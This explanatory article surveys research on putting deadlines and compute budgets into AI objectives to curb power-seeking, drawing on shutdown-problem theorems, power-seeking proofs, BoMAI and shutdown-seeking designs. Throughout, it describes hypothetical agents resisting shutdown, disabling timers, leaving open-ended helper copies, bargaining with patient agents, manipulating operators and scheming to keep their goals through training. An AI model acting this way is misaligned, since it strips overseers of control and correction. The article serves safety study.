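# Deadlines and Compute Budgets in an AI System's Goals

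## What it means to put a deadline or compute budget in an AI's goal

An AI system's objective is the result it chooses its actions to achieve, such as a won chess game, a correct answer or a stack of folded shirts. In much theoretical work on AI, the objective has no end date. Some AI safety researchers propose adding a deadline, after which results count for nothing, or lowering the system's score for the computing it uses. They hope such a system would have no reason to gather resources, resist shutdown or make plans that span years.

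Suppose someone asks a household robot to fold a basket of laundry within ten minutes. That limit can be placed in the robot's objective, so that a shirt folded in the eleventh minute is worth nothing to it. It can be part of the robot's training, if every practice run lasted ten minutes. It can be in the instructions, which the robot may take into account or ignore. Or it can be enforced by a timer that cuts the power. Robots with these four kinds of limit might ordinarily behave alike, but their incentives differ, and they would behave differently once something other than folding would help them get more laundry folded.

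### Why open-ended goals cause worry

Suppose a robot has the goal of folding as much laundry as possible, with no end date, and it folds one shirt a minute. Building a second robot would take it an hour, leaving sixty shirts unfolded. The second robot would make up that loss in its first hour of work, and every shirt it folded after that would be a gain. By the same reasoning, the robot should protect its power supply and stop its owner from switching it off, since it can't fold without power. None of these steps is stated in the goal, but they all follow from it, given enough time and a robot able to work them out.

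This pattern is called long-horizon instrumental behavior, which means gaining resources, influence or continued operation now because they will help later. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains that whatever outcome an agent prefers, having more options makes it more likely that a good one is within reach, so survival, resources, better cognitive abilities and protection against changes to the goal all tend to help. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the goal itself need not be harmful. The danger comes from conflict with people, who can switch the system off or who need the same resources.

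The effect has appeared in practice on a small scale. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents were rewarded only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders, yet they learned to seize boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith cites the case with some caution, because it is unclear how much planning such simple agents do, and treats the general tendency as an empirical claim that could fail for particular systems. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default? (2025)* defends a qualified version of the claim. The theory predicts nothing when no available option gives clearly more power than the others, which is true in many situations. It predicts most when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

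With a ten-minute deadline, a robot that starts the hour-long project of building a second robot gives up ten shirts and gains none. Carlsmith argues more generally that an agent with short-term objectives has weaker reasons for deception or resource-gathering that helps only in the long run. A deadline doesn't rule out harmful behavior, though. Locking the laundry-room door takes a few seconds and might make up for that time by minute three, and a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time.

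### Reward, episodes, horizons and discounting

Most of the relevant theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. A reward is a number, here one point per folded shirt. An episode is one run of the task, after which the trainer totals the reward and resets the environment, here by putting the shirts back in the basket. The horizon is how far ahead outcomes still affect the agent's choices. When the length of an episode is fixed and known in advance, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the task a finite horizon problem.

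Researchers often shorten the horizon more gradually, with a discount factor. This is a number between 0 and 1, written γ, by which they multiply a reward once for each step of delay. The quantity that the agent tries to maximize is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. At 0.99 it is worth about 0.90. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent completely myopic. There is another way to read the same number: an agent with discount factor γ behaves as if the whole interaction had a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step. A factor of 0.9 therefore corresponds to an expected life of about ten steps. If each step of the laundry robot lasts a minute, that is ten minutes.

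Discounting is still not a deadline, because it shrinks distant rewards without ever reducing them to zero, so a large enough reward can outweigh the delay. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 40,000 a hundred steps away is worth slightly more than a reward of 1 now. Under a true deadline, every shirt counts in full up to the tenth minute, and nothing after that counts, however large the reward.

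A short horizon can also move forward as time passes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead but goes on acting indefinitely. It never works on a capability that would become useful only beyond those steps. A laundry robot of this type that plans ten minutes ahead would not spend an hour building a helper, but at every moment it has some reason to keep itself running for the next ten minutes. For a robot with a fixed deadline, that reason fades as the deadline approaches.

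### Four places for the same ten minutes

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that it matters whether a time limit is part of the agent's task, and begins with tasks where it is. In the simplest example, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 point but lands it in a trap where it loses a point at each later step. If the episode has a fixed end, the best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before the agent loses any points. An agent that can't tell how much time remains can't learn this plan, and does best by never jumping.

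The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for moving forward. Given the remaining time as an input, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end, in what the researchers call a photo finish. It would have fallen to the floor if the run had lasted a second longer. A time limit in the objective removes the incentive to seek later benefits, but also the incentive to avoid later harm. The laundry robot gains nothing from a plan that produces results only tomorrow, and it loses nothing by leaving the basket at the top of the stairs at nine minutes and fifty-nine seconds. It still loses if it is switched off at minute four, so it has some reason to avoid an early shutdown. One variant, the shutdown timer, adds a heavy penalty for still running once the time is up.

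Trainers also use time limits simply because frequent resets expose the agent to more varied situations. Pardo and colleagues treat this as a separate case, in which the learning algorithm should not treat a reset as the end of the task. When time runs out, the algorithm adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed had the run continued. With that correction, the one-legged robot trained on episodes of just 200 steps, about a second and a half of simulated time, and learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Likewise, a robot that has folded laundry only in ten-minute sessions may have learned to fold for as long as it can.

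The effect of a stated limit depends on the AI's existing objective. Suppose an owner asks a robot to fold the laundry within ten minutes. If the robot's objective is to do as its owner asks, the limit changes what counts as success. If its objective is folded laundry, the robot only learns when it is likely to be interrupted and can plan around that. The robot also needs some way to tell the time, which a language model working only with text may not have.

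An external cutoff leaves the system's objective unchanged. A timer that cuts the power at ten minutes will stop a robot with an open-ended goal if the timer works, but until then the robot has a reason to disable it or to start something that will continue without the robot. A robot whose objective ends at ten minutes has no such reason, because it has nothing to gain by running longer. The systems that most need a cutoff therefore also have the most reason to resist it. Developers can combine a cutoff with a time-limited objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends what it calls bounded autonomy, in which a system carries out well-defined tasks with clearly limited resources and a person issues the commands.

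### Short training does not guarantee a short goal

In myopic training, as the DeepMind paper describes it, the trainer strengthens or weakens an action based only on its results within a limited time. A myopic goal concerns only the near term, whatever training produced it. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes the two and holds that myopic training may produce short-sighted thinking but does not guarantee it. The essay uses "reward" for what the training environment gives out and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximize. A trainer sets the reward directly but can only influence the utility.

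Carlsmith's later report *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a system trained to collect gold coins in a ten-minute window. It could learn the goal "get coins in these ten minutes" or the goal "get as many coins as possible over all time". The two might earn exactly the same reward, as long as collecting coins now is the best way to achieve both. Training that evaluates only the ten minutes can't directly distinguish between them. A limit on a model's working time also doesn't necessarily limit the period its goal covers. A model given five minutes for a mathematics problem may still have the goal that someone solves it, even after the five minutes are up.

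However, a model with a long-term goal wastes effort on things that training does not reward, and sometimes does things that reduce its reward. Carlsmith imagines the mathematics model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, which training would penalize. Developers can strengthen this pressure against long-term goals by offering the model a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalizing it if it waits. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal could take the coins now to prevent training from changing its goal.

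The length of an episode is not always obvious. Engineers may call one conversation, or one predicted word, an episode, while the training rewards the system for preparing for later ones. For example, language models produce text piece by piece, but *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that training improves accuracy over the whole sequence, so it can strengthen a computation at one position because that computation helps at later ones. Designers can also use short-sighted training to produce far-sighted behavior on purpose. In the method *MONA* (2025), an overseer approves actions that look useful for the future, and the agent learns to take them without optimizing the later outcome.

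### A limit on time and a limit on computing

Many current AI systems are reasoning models, which are language models that developers train to write out intermediate thinking before they answer. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token it writes requires more computation. Researchers therefore usually measure how much computing a model uses on a problem by counting its thinking tokens, the ones it writes before its answer.

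An objective can penalize a model for each thinking token it produces. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each thinking token subtracts 0.0001. Another 2,000 tokens then subtract 0.2 points, so they are worth producing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. Unlike a deadline, such a penalty also gives the model a reason to write down less of its thinking, which people use to oversee it. The DeepMind paper cites experiments in which monitors that read the written thinking caught far more cheating than monitors that saw only the actions.

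A charge for computing does not depend on the date. A system can use a great deal of computing in very little time. Ten thousand processors running for ten minutes do as much work as one processor running for nearly seventy days. A system can also run for years on very little computing. A program that runs for one second a day uses about an hour of computing in a decade, and it could spend that decade waiting for an investment to mature. A laundry robot with only a deadline may have a reason to seek more processors, because faster planning gets more shirts folded before the deadline. With only a compute charge, the robot has a reason to compute less, but a slow plan that needs little computing remains as attractive as before.

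A system may not distinguish deadlines from compute budgets the way its designers do. Carlsmith distinguishes calendar time from "model time", which might be measured in tokens, simulated steps or keystrokes. The relation between them changes whenever a user takes a day to reply or a simulation runs at a different speed. A model that has learned in a simulator to finish its tasks in a hundred keystrokes has learned a budget, but it is an open question how many hours that budget would amount to in an office.

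### What the evidence has to settle

The hope behind these proposals is that a system with a limit in its objective would lack reasons for long-horizon instrumental behavior, and that developers can build such a system and tell that they have. Evidence for either claim is often irrelevant to the other.

Mathematical proofs can establish what an ideal agent with a given objective would do in a precisely described world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a well-known set of such results by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future and aim to show that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favor keeping options open. But we can't infer from a theorem about most reward functions which one a training run will produce. Informal arguments can also cover systems and environments that no one has modeled.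 A single good counterexample can refute a claim that a deadline makes a system safe, though informal arguments are poor guides to how often the counterexample would occur.

Training experiments address the second part by showing what systems learn when someone shortens the horizon or penalizes compute use. But in April 2025 the DeepMind paper reported that most methods for limiting how hard or how far ahead a system optimizes had not been tested on frontier systems, with myopic training plus approval as the notable exception. Experiments also measure behavior, which may not reveal the goal. A robot that stops folding at ten minutes might have a goal that ends there, or it might be following instructions.

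An advantage of testing finished models is that they are the systems people care about. A tester can change a stated budget or an external cutoff in minutes, whereas changing the objective requires retraining the model. Such tests can therefore reveal a good deal about how models perform and behave under time pressure, but much less about a model whose goal contains the deadline. Reports from systems in use also describe failures that no tester thought to look for, though they usually lack a comparison run that differs only in having no limit.

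## What the proofs say about agents with short horizons

Take an agent that earns 1 point at every step for as long as it runs. Someone is about to switch it off, and the agent can give up points now to stop that from happening. With a discount factor of γ, everything it would earn from the next step onward is worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

to it now, so that is the most it will pay. At a discount factor of 0.9 the sum is 9, and at 0.99 it is 99. An agent that doesn't discount but has a deadline H steps away will pay up to H. If there is only a one in ten chance that the person flips the switch, each price falls to a tenth.

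A shorter horizon therefore reduces the most reward an agent will give up to keep running, but this maximum reaches zero only if the agent ignores even the next step or its deadline has arrived. The agent resists only if resisting takes less reward than the maximum. At a discount factor of 0.9, it will give up 8 points to disable a switch, but not 10. The discounting agent's maximum stays at 9 points for as long as it exists, while the maximum for the agent with a deadline drops by 1 with each step.

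### Patience against shutdown

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves a much more general version of this result. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley writes each possible future as a list of numbers that measure how far the agent achieves its goal at each step. For an agent whose goal is to discover facts, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that it discovers six facts, then two, and then shuts down because someone has pressed the button.

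The theorem has four assumptions about the agent's preferences. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available. It is indifferent between futures with the same numbers at every step and the same time of shutdown. For any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Thornley also assumes patience, which here means the agent would accept a loss now for a large enough gain later. In symbols, it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, where e is the loss and k is how many times larger the later gain has to be. It also prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it would turn down an extra e now if it meant losing l times as much later.

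The proof compares ⟨i, j⟩, in which the agent keeps running, with ⟨i, shutdown⟩. If the agent prefers to keep running, one half of the patience condition implies that it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, and so by transitivity to ⟨i, shutdown⟩. It would therefore give up e now to prevent the shutdown and get j + ke later. If it prefers to shut down, the other half of the condition implies by the same reasoning that it would give up e to bring the shutdown about. If it is indifferent, it would do either. The more patient the agent, the smaller k and l can be, so the more it will give up for the same later gain.

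Thornley's example shows that an agent needs little patience to resist shutdown. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first seems barely patient enough to be useful. If it also doesn't care whether it shuts down before or after a step in which it discovers nothing, it will give up all 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step. An agent that discounts future rewards will do the same if its discount factor is above 50/101, or about 0.495. At that factor, a reward five steps away is worth about 3 percent of an immediate one.

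Thornley considers training agents to be impatient by giving less reward for facts discovered later, and calls the approach promising. But making an agent more impatient makes it less useful as well as reducing what it will give up to control the button. An agent with no patience would take whatever action gave the most reward at the next step, and since a step is just the gap between two actions, it would look to us as if it were flailing. Thornley concludes that the approach depends on whether people can ensure that tampering with the button requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

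An agent with a ten-minute deadline is fully patient about trades within the ten minutes, so the theorem applies there. But it won't accept any loss in minute nine for a gain in minute twelve. A deadline can therefore leave an agent able to do ten minutes of competent work while removing its reason to give anything up for control over a button that someone might press next week, and it separates the two more cleanly than a discount factor can.

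David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to inferring real danger from Thornley's theorems. His objection concerns an earlier theorem in the same paper, which shows that agents with a preference about the button will act on it. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once its owner says "drop it", the dog would rather drop it. Similarly, a request to shut down might change what an agent believes, since people who ask urgently probably have a reason. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also count defiance as bad in itself.

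The same reply bears on the theorem about patience. An agent that minds having disobeyed can prefer one future to another even when the facts discovered and the shutdown time are the same in both. This violates the second assumption unless obedience is part of the score. Thornley anticipates a similar reply and doubts that anyone could be sure of training a general enough and strong enough aversion to tampering. The agent might learn to avoid only the tricks that trainers had penalized, and a patient agent would sacrifice a lot to find a new one. Thorstad answers that we would need to train that specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise indifferent to what people want. Neither position has been proved. Thornley also considers dropping the third assumption, and researchers have since trained simple agents to be neutral about how long they run.

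### Counting reward functions

Thornley's theorem starts from whatever preferences an agent has, whereas Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how often shutdown is a bad choice across all the reward functions an agent could have. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one to another, and treat shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave. They study optimal policies, which are rules for choosing actions that earn the most reward possible. To find what holds for "most" reward functions, they take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favor each action.

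An agent's discount factor can change how often it prefers to be switched off. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor that leads to 99 rooms, in any of which it can stay forever, and that rewards are shuffled at random among the states. If the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, the one step in the corridor makes no difference, so it should end up in whichever of the 100 final states has the highest reward. That state is "off" 1 time in 100. An agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the next step, so it compares the reward for "off" with the reward for the corridor, and each is equally likely to be higher.

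Between the two extremes, the odds depend on how much weight the rooms carry. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the chance that the agent avoids shutdown works out to

½(1 − γ) + 0.99γ

because the corridor averages ½, the best of 99 rooms averages 0.99, and the discount factor sets the weight on each. That gives about 55 percent at a discount factor of 0.1, 75 percent at 0.5 and 94 percent at 0.9. A low discount factor makes the agent less likely to avoid shutdown, but only because it can't see most of what it would be missing.

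Turner and colleagues' strongest general results apply to agents that maximize average reward, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. For these agents, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown as long as there are other states in which the agent could settle. In their Pac-Man example, most reward functions favor staying alive, even ones that look nothing like the game's own score. Another of their theorems covers every discount factor but requires a symmetry that few environments have. The futures open to the agent after one of two actions must include a step-for-step copy of those open to it after the other. For discount factors just below 1, they only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

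Their measure of power is how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, starting with the next step, averaged over many possible reward functions. In one of their examples, being shut down has a power of ½, and being free to stay put or move to one other place has a power of ⅔. Neither number changes with the discount factor, so impatience doesn't remove the advantage of having options. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that impatience changes the kind of power an agent seeks: greedier optimal policies might tend to accumulate power that is useful soon, and very patient ones power that is useful much later.

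Thorstad's other paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), contains the main objections to drawing practical conclusions from these theorems. One is that avoiding shutdown doesn't imply disempowering humanity, because an agent might keep its options open in order to save whales. Another is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions now favor going to Dreamland. If we accept that conclusion, the danger has an easy fix. But if we think a sensible agent would see counting sheep forever as much the same as being off, we no longer believe that we can predict what agents will do by counting states.

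Thorstad's third objection is to shuffling rewards at all. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would be a robber if the values were swapped. That doesn't make the person lucky to be honest, because upbringing and experience produced those values and could not easily have produced the reverse. Thorstad makes the same objection to a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about trained agents. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. They show that, if the discount factor is high enough, any such function that favors shutdown in a new situation has a counterpart, with two rewards swapped, that opposes it. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one either.

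These objections seem right about the limits of what we can infer from a count of reward functions, and they apply equally to the reassuring end of the range. The even odds at a discount factor of 0 also come from counting shuffles, so they don't show that any particular impatient agent is safe. The objections don't affect the calculation at the start of this section, because it concerns one agent with one known goal.

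### The shutdown timer

In the model that Turner and colleagues use, a state gives the same reward whenever the agent reaches it. A designer can instead make the reward depend on time as well as state, as with the laundry robot's deadline. An agent with only a deadline has no reason to keep running afterward, but it also has no reason to stop unless the designer adds the shutdown timer.

Suppose a task lasts T steps, with a reward between m and M at each step. The agent's work can then change the total reward by at most S = T(M − m). In one extra step after the task, the agent gets 0 if it is off and loses C × S if it is still running, where the designer picks C > 1.

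Now let p be the probability that an optimal agent is off in time. Even if it does its task perfectly, its expected total is at most TM − (1 − p)CS. A policy that is certain to be off in time, and does the task as badly as possible, still gets at least Tm. The optimal agent can't do worse than that, so

TM − (1 − p)CS ≥ Tm.

Since TM − Tm is just S, dividing by S leaves (1 − p)C ≤ 1, and therefore

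p ≥ 1 − 1/C.

For a robot that folds at most one shirt a minute for ten minutes, S is 10. With C = 100, the penalty is 1,000 points, and the robot shuts down in time with a probability of at least 99 percent. A 1 percent risk of the penalty lowers its expected score by 10 points, the most it can earn from the task. The robot would accept a risk that high only if it had to fold nothing to be sure of shutting down in time. If it can be sure of shutting down in time by folding just one fewer shirt, it won't accept a risk above 0.1 percent.

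The proof assumes that some policy makes shutdown certain. If the best the robot can manage is 99.9 percent, the guarantee slips only slightly, to 98.9 percent, but the incentives change more. The remaining 0.1 percent chance of staying on lowers the robot's expected score by one point, so it would give up as much as a shirt to make its shutdown more certain. If a designer raised C to 100,000 to tighten the guarantee, the same 0.1 percent would become an expected loss of 100 points, ten times what the laundry is worth. The robot would then do almost anything to make its shutdown more certain, and it would have many ways to try if its clock were unreliable or it could build a helper.

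Within its assumptions, the timer avoids a central difficulty with shutdown buttons. Whether someone presses a button can depend on what the agent does, so the agent may have a reason to interfere, but the tenth minute arrives whatever the robot does. The robot also gains nothing by slowing its own clock, because it judges that plan by its present objective, under which running late is a disaster. But people have no say once the timer starts, and the robot would still get less laundry done if someone stopped it early. Suppose it can secure itself against interruption by spending the first two of its ten minutes on that. It then gives up two shirts in ten, which is worthwhile if it would otherwise face more than a 20 percent chance of being shut down at the outset.

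### A sealed room

The timer controls when results stop counting, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do before then. In ten minutes, a robot with a telephone could persuade someone to come and help. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which uses walls to prevent this.

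A computer running BoMAI sits in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while its only door is shut. The button that opens the door first ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. The next episode starts only when an operator comes in and begins it. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode alone. It might be able to persuade the operator to do something in the outside world, but the episode's rewards are fixed before the operator leaves, so nothing that happens outside can raise them.

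The limit in BoMAI's objective works because the room is sealed. In an open world, ten minutes is long enough for an agent to act on its surroundings and get something useful back. In the sealed room, the outside world would be of no use to BoMAI even if an episode lasted all day. BoMAI could still seek power over things in the room, including the operator's opinion of its work. Cohen and colleagues accept that it has a reason to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct, but they regard this as a failure that people can survive and fix.

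"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves two results about BoMAI as the number of episodes grows without end. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions so that BoMAI can learn from them. The first result is that BoMAI comes to earn at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the chance that it hands an episode to the mentor approaches zero. This requires that BoMAI's initial hypotheses include the true description of the world and of the mentor's behavior. To satisfy that assumption, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives, and the researchers say that nobody could run it.

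The second result, about ambition, depends on more than the room. BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it might learn the wrong thing. The operator's reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory. An agent could hypothesize that its reward is whatever that memory cell finally holds, even if someone outside has tampered with it. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits all the evidence as well as the true one. An agent that believed it would have a reason to influence the world outside the room.

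To discourage such hypotheses, the designers give BoMAI less initial confidence in models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. Tracking the outside world as well as the room should take more memory than tracking the room alone. Assuming that it does, and that nobody has tampered with the computer, they prove that from some episode onward BoMAI will always plan with a model in which outside events can't affect its reward, with a probability that can be brought as close to 1 as desired by making the memory penalty severe enough.

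The assumption about memory deserves the most scrutiny, since the safety result fails without it. Cohen and colleagues support it by noting that memory use grew with the size of the environment among reasonably successful agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks. That is thin evidence about how an extremely capable system would model a room and the planet around it. The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes unambitious. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal reasons to expect good behavior before then. The guarantee is therefore of limited value if the system can already cause serious harm in its early episodes.

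### Agents that want to be off

All of the agents so far lose something if they are shut down early. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose instead building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get work out of such a system, its designers put obstacles between it and the off switch. For example, they might lock the switch in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and promise access in return for finished tasks. The system does the tasks unless it has learned to hack, in which case it opens the safe and turns itself off, so a worrying new ability leads to a shutdown even if nobody has noticed the ability.

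Goldstein and Robinson also consider what a system does after it has succeeded. A system told to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it may keep checking, and gathering resources for the checking, indefinitely. They think a goal with a deadline may be less prone to this, unless the system is unsure what time it is. They think a goal of shutdown does better, because a system that has shut down can't keep checking, though it could still take excessive precautions beforehand.

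This is an argument, not a theorem. In Thornley's terms, such a system falls on the other side of the same trade-off, because it will make sacrifices to cause its own shutdown. It might do so by manipulating or frightening people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this objection and consider it less serious than it looks. A robot with a shutdown timer wants its full ten minutes, whereas a shutdown-seeking robot under their proposal would willingly stop after one and folds shirts only because that is the quickest way to get shut down.

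*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea in more detail, giving the system a primary goal of shutting down and a secondary goal of being helpful if it can't. The system sits inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers that restrict what software can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability people would worry about lets the system get out and reach a simple, fast off switch just outside. For instance, if people worry about unrestricted internet access, visiting a particular website could trigger the shutdown. The outer barrier is as strong as the designers can make it.

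Much can still go wrong with a system that has the goal of shutting itself down. It might create other powerful systems to make sure that it stays off, or spend a long time arranging the world in favor of its plan. People might come to depend on a system that one day escapes and shuts itself off. They might also respond to each shutdown by restarting the system behind a stronger barrier, until even a system with dangerous abilities can't get past it. Conitzer doubts that anyone could prove even that adding the shutdown goal does no harm, because without it a powerful system that escaped might, by luck, have been good for us. A proof would have to assume that we want every system off once its abilities make us uncomfortable.

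### Optimal agents with the stated objective

The results about rewards and deadlines describe agents that choose the best available actions for an objective someone has written down. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal in complicated environments. This need not matter much, at least for the shutdown timer. If the laundry robot's expected score is 50 points below the best possible, a shortfall five times what the laundry is worth, its chance of shutting down in time is still at least 94 percent by the same algebra, because the penalty of 1,000 is much larger than the shortfall.

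The other half of the assumption has no such margin. If training has left the robot with an open-ended goal, that goal doesn't include the penalty, and the bound doesn't apply at all. Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the objective directly into the algorithm, but nobody can run that algorithm. People can run language models, but Conitzer points out that a goal given in the prompt is only one of the things that shape a model's output. If a model has been trained to complete every objective it receives, and is told to shut down quickly and to be helpful only if it can't do so, it might put off the shutdown until it has finished helping.

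## Arguments that a deadline in the goal can fail

The reassuring results about deadlines assume that the agent knows the time, works alone and has the goal its designers wrote down. Critics have challenged each assumption. Most of their objections accept that the agent cares about nothing after the deadline, but show how it could still do lasting harm. On this view, a deadline removes one motive for long-horizon instrumental behavior, but designers have to control other things as well. A more basic objection is that training a system on short tasks may never give it a goal with a deadline, in which case the proposal fails for that system.

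### Doubts about the clock and the count

Suppose the laundry robot's clock shows that its ten minutes are up, but the robot thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the clock is fast. Folding another shirt earns one point if time remains and nothing if it doesn't. Folding therefore has an expected value of 0.001 points and stopping has an expected value of zero, so the robot keeps folding. An hour later, it will still act on whatever strange explanation would mean that only nine minutes have passed, because its actions can earn points only in that case.

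A small penalty for running changes this, as long as the penalty still counts after the deadline. If each extra minute uses electricity that the robot values at a hundredth of a shirt, the robot stops once it is more than 99 percent sure that time is up. But if electricity also stops mattering at ten minutes, the robot keeps going, because it considers only the case where time remains, and in that case a whole shirt outweighs a hundredth of one. The penalty in the shutdown timer works because it applies after the deadline.

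Doubt about success can also keep an agent busy, as in Goldstein and Robinson's example of a system that keeps checking its paperclips. The argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one chapter, describes an agent that wants only ten paperclips but always gains more from becoming surer of the count than from stopping. With no other use for its resources, the agent could turn most of what it can reach into equipment for checking. Bostrom calls this outcome infrastructure profusion.

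People don't recount their paperclips forever, because they have other things to do. Even an agent with a single goal can have a reason to stop if acting on a tiny doubt is itself risky. Suppose its goal is to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. Taking over the planet to recheck this year's count might provoke resistance or cause a disaster, and either could ruin next year's production. After thousands of recounts, those risks are surely greater than the chance that the count is still wrong. This reply is weaker for an agent too powerful to fear resistance, and it depends on the agent caring about next year.

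A deadline deals with rechecking more directly. Before the deadline, the agent can count its paperclips again and replace a missing one. Afterward, nothing it finds can change whether it had ten in time. A robot told to fold one shirt "as soon as possible" won't gather resources first, since that would delay the shirt, but once it has folded the shirt it could go on checking indefinitely that it did. With a fixed deadline, the only remaining doubt is about the clock, and a lasting penalty can make that doubt too small to act on.

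### Helpers with no deadline

A robot whose shirt-folding goal ends after ten minutes has no reason to spend an hour building a helper. But if it can start one in thirty seconds by copying software onto a spare machine, the helper may fold enough shirts to make up for the lost time. After the tenth minute, the robot has no use for the helper and no reason to make it stop. Writing an end date into the helper's goal would take time that the robot could spend folding, so it might leave behind a system with an open-ended goal.

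Even an exact copy may not stop on time. If the original's goal is to have shirts folded by 10:10, the copy's goal also ends at 10:10. But if the goal is to have shirts folded within ten minutes of starting, a copy that starts at minute nine has until minute nineteen, and could make another copy before then.

Designers can try to treat any helpers the agent builds as part of the agent. They could reward the agent for being off at the end, and count it as off only if a person who saw the final state of the world would agree that it and all its successors had stopped. This depends on people being able to recognize a successor. Penalizing the agent only for its own running time would make the problem worse, since it could build a strong helper and switch itself off at once. So a deadline removes the reason to build helpers that become useful only in the long run, but designers need some other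 way to control helpers that become useful quickly.

### Paid by someone more patient

The AI researcher John Wentworth has pointed out that the robot may share the world with agents that do care about next year. These agents can help the robot now in exchange for help that benefits them later. For example, a burglar could fold twenty shirts in return for a copy of the house key. In Wentworth's own example, the robot creates a long-lived AI to seize resources and promises those resources to someone who will help with the laundry today.

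*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses its title for AIs motivated to do well in training and evaluations. One such AI might want only a high reward in the current episode. A follow-up, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, argues that other AIs, or people trying to take power, could easily win the help of many such systems, because these systems want so little. Developers can benefit from this too, by offering a system most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. If a burglar offers the laundry robot twenty shirts for its help, the owner can easily match the offer. This works best if the robot's goal has a ceiling, because a robot that always wants more shirts will always have a reason to consider another offer.

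A reward that arrives after the deadline shouldn't tempt an agent whose goal ends on a particular date, but it could tempt one that wants reward for its present actions, whenever it comes. Redwood Research raises the speculative possibility that such an AI would expect a future AI to take over and reward it retroactively for helping. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses a stranger version that could affect even a model with a strict deadline. The model suspects that it is in a simulation run by AIs that have already taken over and will reward it within the episode for siding with them. Carlsmith considers this highly speculative because the model would have to reach several quite specific conclusions about who is simulating it and why.

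Short-lived agents might also bargain with one another. Suppose an investor starts a new trading agent each morning, with the goal of making as much money as possible by evening. Today's agent would earn more if yesterday's had set up profitable trades for it, but yesterday's agent had no reason to do so because today's has no way to pay it back. The bargain becomes possible if the agents' working hours overlap, so that each can pay the one before it while both are running. It might also be possible if each agent reasons that others just like it will make the same choice. Through a long chain of such bargains, the agents could pursue power over years even though none of them cares about more than a day. Repeated retraining can also favor agents that help their successors, even without a bargain.

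### Imitating people who plan ahead

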